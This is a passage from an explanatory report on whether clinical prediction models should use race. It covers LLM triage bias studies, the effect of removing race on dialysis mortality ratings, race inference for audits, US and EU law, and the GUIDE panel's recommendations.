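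Deleting the labels would remove every difference that Omar and colleagues measured, because the 32 versions of a case would then be identical. That is little evidence that deletion would work on real notes, where the rest of the text also varies between groups. If nurses write "demanding" more often about Black patients, deleting the word "Black" leaves "demanding" in the prompt. Deleting labels would also remove facts such as sex when the model needs them.

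Patients' own messages vary even more. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed medically irrelevant features of patients' messages. They added typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrasing or dramatic language, and in some versions swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or have a test.

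The altered messages made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Dramatic language and slang had the largest effect. Someone who is anxious, or who writes English with difficulty, could therefore get less care without mentioning race, sex or nationality. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men, and the difference persisted when the researchers removed references to gender.

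That last finding is the more direct evidence against relying on deletion, but it has two possible explanations. The models may have inferred gender from what remained in the message, or women's messages may have described problems on which the models were less accurate for everyone. In the second case, redaction would not help. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the size of these effects may have changed.

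A hospital can repeat both kinds of test on the model it plans to use. Changing only a stated attribute shows whether the model responds to the label, and rewriting the same symptoms in different styles shows whether it responds to how a patient writes. Neither test can detect an error or omission in the original note, such as a bruise that nobody recorded. To find those, the hospital needs clinicians to examine a sample of patients independently and compare their findings with the model's advice in each group.

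## Law, guidance and the data needed to check a model

A hospital can leave race out of a model and still check its errors by race, but only if someone records patients' race. In July 2025 the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms, including the one staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* reports that the older version of this form supplied data to the national database on kidney disease. Medicare had also used the answers to rate dialysis centres.

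### How a dialysis rating can change when care has not

Medicare judges each centre partly by its standardised mortality ratio, which *The profile inter‐unit reliability* defines as

SMR = O ÷ E

A centre's mortality ratio is O/E, where O is the number of deaths among its patients and E is the number expected if they had died at the national rate for patients with the same recorded characteristics. A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. Statisticians estimate how much each characteristic matters by fitting a regression for survival time that compares patients within the same centre. This keeps the race term from simply reflecting differences in quality between the centres that Black and White patients use.

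Black Americans live longer on dialysis than White Americans. *Black ethnicity predicts better survival on dialysis despite greater deprivation and co-morbidity*, a British study, cites five-year survival in the US of 38% for Black patients and 32% for White patients, after adjustment for age, sex and the cause of the kidney disease. Leaving race out of the formula for expected deaths therefore raises the number expected at a centre with many Black patients, which lowers the centre's ratio of actual to expected deaths.

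Suppose the yearly risk of death is 15% for Black patients and 20% for White patients who are otherwise alike, and 35% of patients nationally are Black. A formula without race then predicts 18.25 deaths among any 100 of these patients.

| Centre with 100 patients | Deaths | Expected with race | Ratio with race | Ratio without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Black, 20 White | 17 | 16.0 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
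| 10 Black, 90 White | 19 | 19.5 | 0.97 | 1.04 |

The centres swap places although nothing about their care has changed.

Kalli Koukounas Green, Amal Trivedi and colleagues simulated this change for 6,895 dialysis centres, using data from 2017 to 2020, and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2026. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients and nearly 22% of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients moved into a better category when the team removed race and ethnicity. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients got worse ratings. The formula's other inputs were evidently poor proxies for race, since good proxies would have kept the ratings roughly the same.

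These figures come from old data. It is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate the ratings without the missing answers, or when patients will see a difference.

### Fair comparison or hidden poor care

Centres with more disadvantaged patients had worse ratings when the formula included race, and removing race almost closed the gap. Whether removing it is an improvement depends on why Black patients live longer on dialysis.

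If Black dialysis patients' survival advantage comes from the patients rather than their treatment, adjusting for race makes the comparison between centres fair. The transplant system is one possible source of the advantage, because healthier Black patients who wait longer for a kidney stay in the dialysis statistics longer. A centre that treats mostly Black patients should then have fewer deaths than average, and a formula without race would give it a better rating because of its patients. That rating could hide poor care from the people most likely to go there.

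The opposite argument is that adjustment hides poor care, because it makes each group's current death rate the standard for that group. If one group dies sooner because centres treat it worse, the formula counts those deaths as expected. This objection usually concerns Black patients, and among those on dialysis it best fits the younger ones. *Do outcomes after kidney transplantation differ for black patients in England* cites an analysis of 1.3 million Americans in which Black patients had a 16% lower death rate than White patients overall, but a higher one below the age of 50 once the researchers took account of transplants. A race term that varied with age would count those extra deaths as expected, while a single race term would hold a centre with many young Black patients to too strict a standard.

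Other research on dialysis offers some support to each side. In *Care Continuity, Nephrologists' Dialysis Facility Preferences, and Outcomes*, 36.0% of Black patients started treatment at a high-quality centre, compared with 46.2% of White patients. This supports the view that the old gap in ratings was real, but the evidence is weaker if the study used the same ratings to measure quality. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that each 10% increase in a centre's share of commercially insured patients was associated with an 8.3% lower mortality ratio. Centres with more of these patients may have more money for care, or their patients may be healthier in ways that the formula misses. If poverty raises the risk of death and the formula only partly accounts for it, removing race could close the gap because two errors cancel out.

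Researchers could investigate this by following Black and White patients within the same centres, but that gets harder each year that patients' forms leave out race. Trivedi warned policymakers about this wider loss of data, which affects the measurement of health trends as well as ratings. KFF's *Elimination of Federal Diversity Initiatives* describes cuts across the federal government to data collection and to the staff who worked on disparities.

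### Auditing with inferred race

An auditor who has no record of race can estimate it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in a certain area. A person with that surname who lives in that area then has an 80% probability of being Black. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

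Estimating race from surnames and neighbourhoods works best where neighbourhoods are segregated. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, and people who marry may take the surname of a spouse from another group. Cheng and colleagues' model failed to identify most Black patients, even when it used first names as well as surnames and neighbourhoods.

Errors about individuals' race often do not cancel out in the averages. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of sick patients, and one is 80% Black and the other 20% Black, with everyone else White. An auditor knows these percentages but not any patient's race. The auditor can count each patient as partly Black and partly White, in proportion to the probabilities, or assign each patient to the more likely group. The table shows the false negative rates the auditor would find with each method in two cases. In the first, the model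 misses 30% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients in both neighbourhoods. In the second, it misses 30% of all sick patients in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 20% in the mostly White one.

| What the errors depend on | True rates, Black and White | Using probabilities | Using the likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% and 20% | 26.8% and 23.2% | 28% and 22% |
| Neighbourhood | 28% and 22% | 28% and 22% | 30% and 20% |

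In the first case, both methods understate the disparity, and using probabilities misses almost two-thirds of it. In the second, using probabilities measures the disparity correctly, while assigning patients to their more likely group overstates it. The auditor cannot tell which case applies without knowing some patients' race.

A hospital can check how accurate its estimates of race are by asking a random sample of patients and comparing their answers with the estimates. It can also look for unequal errors by insurance, language or postcode, which may reveal a problem but not who it affects most. The proxy audit does not remove the need for recorded race, because its second model has to be trained on it. Inferred race is also not enough for some remedies. For example, a transplant programme could hardly restore years of waiting time to a kidney patient based on a race inferred from their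 surname.

### What American law asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes a formula worked out by hand as well as a neural network.

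The rule has three parts, all of which were still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in July 2026. A hospital must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. It has an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those attributes, and it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The rule does not ban race as an input or define reasonable efforts.

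The second part seems to favor unawareness, because hospitals have no duty under it to identify tools that leave out sensitive attributes. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. Most clinical formulas use age or sex, however, and are still covered. The care-management score that ranked Black patients too low used both, so a hospital would have had to identify it. The third part would then have required attention to discrimination from the score's use, not only to its age and sex inputs. An X-ray network that receives only pixels is more likely to fall outside the duty to identify tools, even if its features reveal race, but the general ban in the first part would still apply to it.

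The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2025) reported that, by then, civil rights officials had said little about how to comply and HHS had taken down information about Section 1557. The American College of Radiology also noted the lack of guidance and a large reorganisation of HHS.

A bigger change came in 2026, when HHS stopped using disparate impact (unequal results, intended or not) to determine discrimination under its Title VI rules (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin. The Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules, so a patient harmed by a model that leaves out race has lost one basis for a complaint. Section 92.210 contains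 a separate ban, but its text leaves unclear whether "discriminate" includes unintended effects.

A change to the Title VI rules does not repeal the Americans with Disabilities Act or Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre, reports that plaintiffs in health care have brought disparate-impact claims mainly under these two disability laws.

HHS still enforces Section 1557. In September 2026, it announced that admissions at Duke's medical school had violated both that section and Title VI (HHS, 2026). The case did not involve a clinical model, but a cautious hospital lawyer would probably now worry more about a formula that includes race than about a race-free formula with unequal results, regardless of which is better for patients.

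### Europe's permission to process sensitive data

European data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk AI systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency patients by urgency and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

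A developer may use ethnicity data to check a model for bias without making ethnicity an input, but must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must record why it needed the ethnicity data, restrict access to them, limit their reuse and apply safeguards such as replacing names with codes. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

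The original permission covers developers but not the hospitals that use their systems. This gap is a problem because the X-ray studies found that a network with equal errors at one hospital could have unequal errors at another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would extend the permission to organisations using AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It would also relax the test for developers of high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and postpone many of the obligations on those systems.

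Permission to process data does not help if nobody has collected the data. For example, a right to check for bias would not have let the developers of the lung equations keep the French records they had to discard.

### When the GUIDE panel would include race

The laws do not settle whether a particular model should use race. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed professional answer in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. Their panel discussed draft statements in five meetings between November 2020 and November 2021, voted anonymously, and kept a statement only if at least 75% agreed with it. Two focus groups of patients also gave their views. The 31 final statements recommend neither removing race from every model nor keeping it by default.

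For decisions that patients and doctors make together, the panel would allow a model to use race if its effect on the prediction is independent of other facts a clinic can obtain, statistically robust, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. By this standard, the case for including race is strong for the advanced breast cancer calculator, which badly underestimated Black women's risk without it. The case is weaker for the old heart disease equations, because removing race changed very few statin recommendations. The panel accepts that a more accurate model may bring only modest clinical benefits, and that a model without race may then be preferable.

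When a model rations care, the panel says instead that the choice to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities, and that developers should examine how the model would distribute the resource among racial groups. In an example with more than a million people who had raised blood sugar, a prevention programme for the quarter at highest risk of diabetes would have had 31% Black participants if the model left out race and 51% if it included race. Ladin and colleagues add that decisions that ration care can overlap with those that don't, since a treatment available to anyone now may later become scarce.

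Two legal principles underlie this division. Anticlassification, the principle that fairness through unawareness follows, forbids treating people differently by race. Antisubordination forbids practices that keep a group disadvantaged, and may require the use of race to prevent that. The panel started from a general objection to using race in models and made exceptions where leaving it out would harm people of colour.

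It also tells developers to report performance separately for each racial group, preferably using calibration and AUC rather than false negative rates. Ladin and colleagues showed why with a simulation of two million patients. They tested the same formula that had generated the outcomes, so the model could not be wrong for either group. The outcome occurred in 7.1% of group A and 13.0% of group B. Calibration was perfect and the AUC was 0.68 in both groups, yet at a 10% threshold the false negative rate was 58% in A and 22% in B. An auditor who looked only at missed cases would have blamed the model for a difference in how common the outcome was. But the clinic would still have missed most of the cases in group A, which is a reason to question the threshold.

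None of these measures detects label bias. For that, the panel advises asking whether the labels probably overstate or understate a group's risk. Doctors tend to miss diabetes more often in disadvantaged groups, which would make Black patients' recorded risk too low. If their recorded risk is still higher, missed diagnoses probably don't explain the difference. This reasoning would not rule out label bias for a condition that doctors diagnose too readily in Black patients.

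### Separating the paths from race to prediction

Schizophrenia is such a condition. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, use it as one of four cases for a test that asks how a sensitive attribute comes to affect a prediction. Let the attribute be 0 or 1, and let W be the patient's medical record. Y(1, W(0)) is the prediction for someone in group 1 whose record is the one they would have had in group 0. In the usual notation,

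direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

The direct effect is the difference made by changing the attribute while keeping the record fixed, as when a doctor reads the same symptoms differently because the patient is Black. The indirect effect is the difference made by changing only the record. The spurious effect is the difference that comes from other factors associated with group, such as how often people see a doctor. Nobody can observe a patient with another group's record, so all three effects are estimates that depend on causal assumptions.

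Kashyap and colleagues compared the direct effect in recorded diagnoses with the effect in models with demographic inputs. The table gives differences in percentage points, and a positive figure means more diagnoses among men or Black patients.

| Disease and comparison | Recorded diagnoses | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Lupus, men and women | −0.2 | −3.8 |
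| Type 2 diabetes, Black and White patients | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Schizophrenia, Black and White patients | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Part of this increase may come from the method. The team turned each prediction into a yes or no using a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a threshold flags many more people than will develop it, so differences between groups can be larger.

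When the team removed race and gender from the inputs, the estimated direct effect of gender stayed above 5 points for heart attack and grew to −8.9 for lupus. A model that never receives gender should have no direct effect of gender, because changing gender while keeping the rest of the record fixed cannot change the prediction. The lupus figure therefore may not mean that unawareness made the model less fair. A likely explanation is that the team estimated the effects from a shortened list of features, so any influence of gender through the omitted features counted as direct. The result is still evidence that information about gender reached the model, but it casts doubt on whether the test can identify the path.

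No remedy worked best for all four diseases. For schizophrenia, choosing features that predicted well but differed little between Black and White patients eliminated the direct effect and left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.758 instead of 0.759. For diabetes, the best model without a direct or indirect effect had an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model.

Someone also has to decide which paths are unfair. For schizophrenia, removing the direct effect of race makes sense if that effect reflects doctors' habit of overdiagnosing Black patients. For diabetes, the effect may reflect real risks missing from the record, and removing it could bring back the underestimates that Coots and colleagues found in models without race. Either way, the test requires data on each patient's race or sex.

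### What patients accept

Ladin and colleagues take seriously the worry that using race would reduce patients' trust, but they know of no direct evidence for it. In a survey of 994 people, 75.3% accepted race as a predictor, compared with 47.1% for postcode.

Developers who drop race and keep postcode have therefore removed the more widely accepted of the two inputs. People may see race as relevant to health but their address as a matter of money or privacy. They might answer differently about a model that rations care, where someone can lose a place because of a predictor.

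The GUIDE panel recommends telling patients when a model uses race, and suggests a plain sentence that lists race alongside age, sex and clinical facts. Patients might also want to know when a model uses their postcode.
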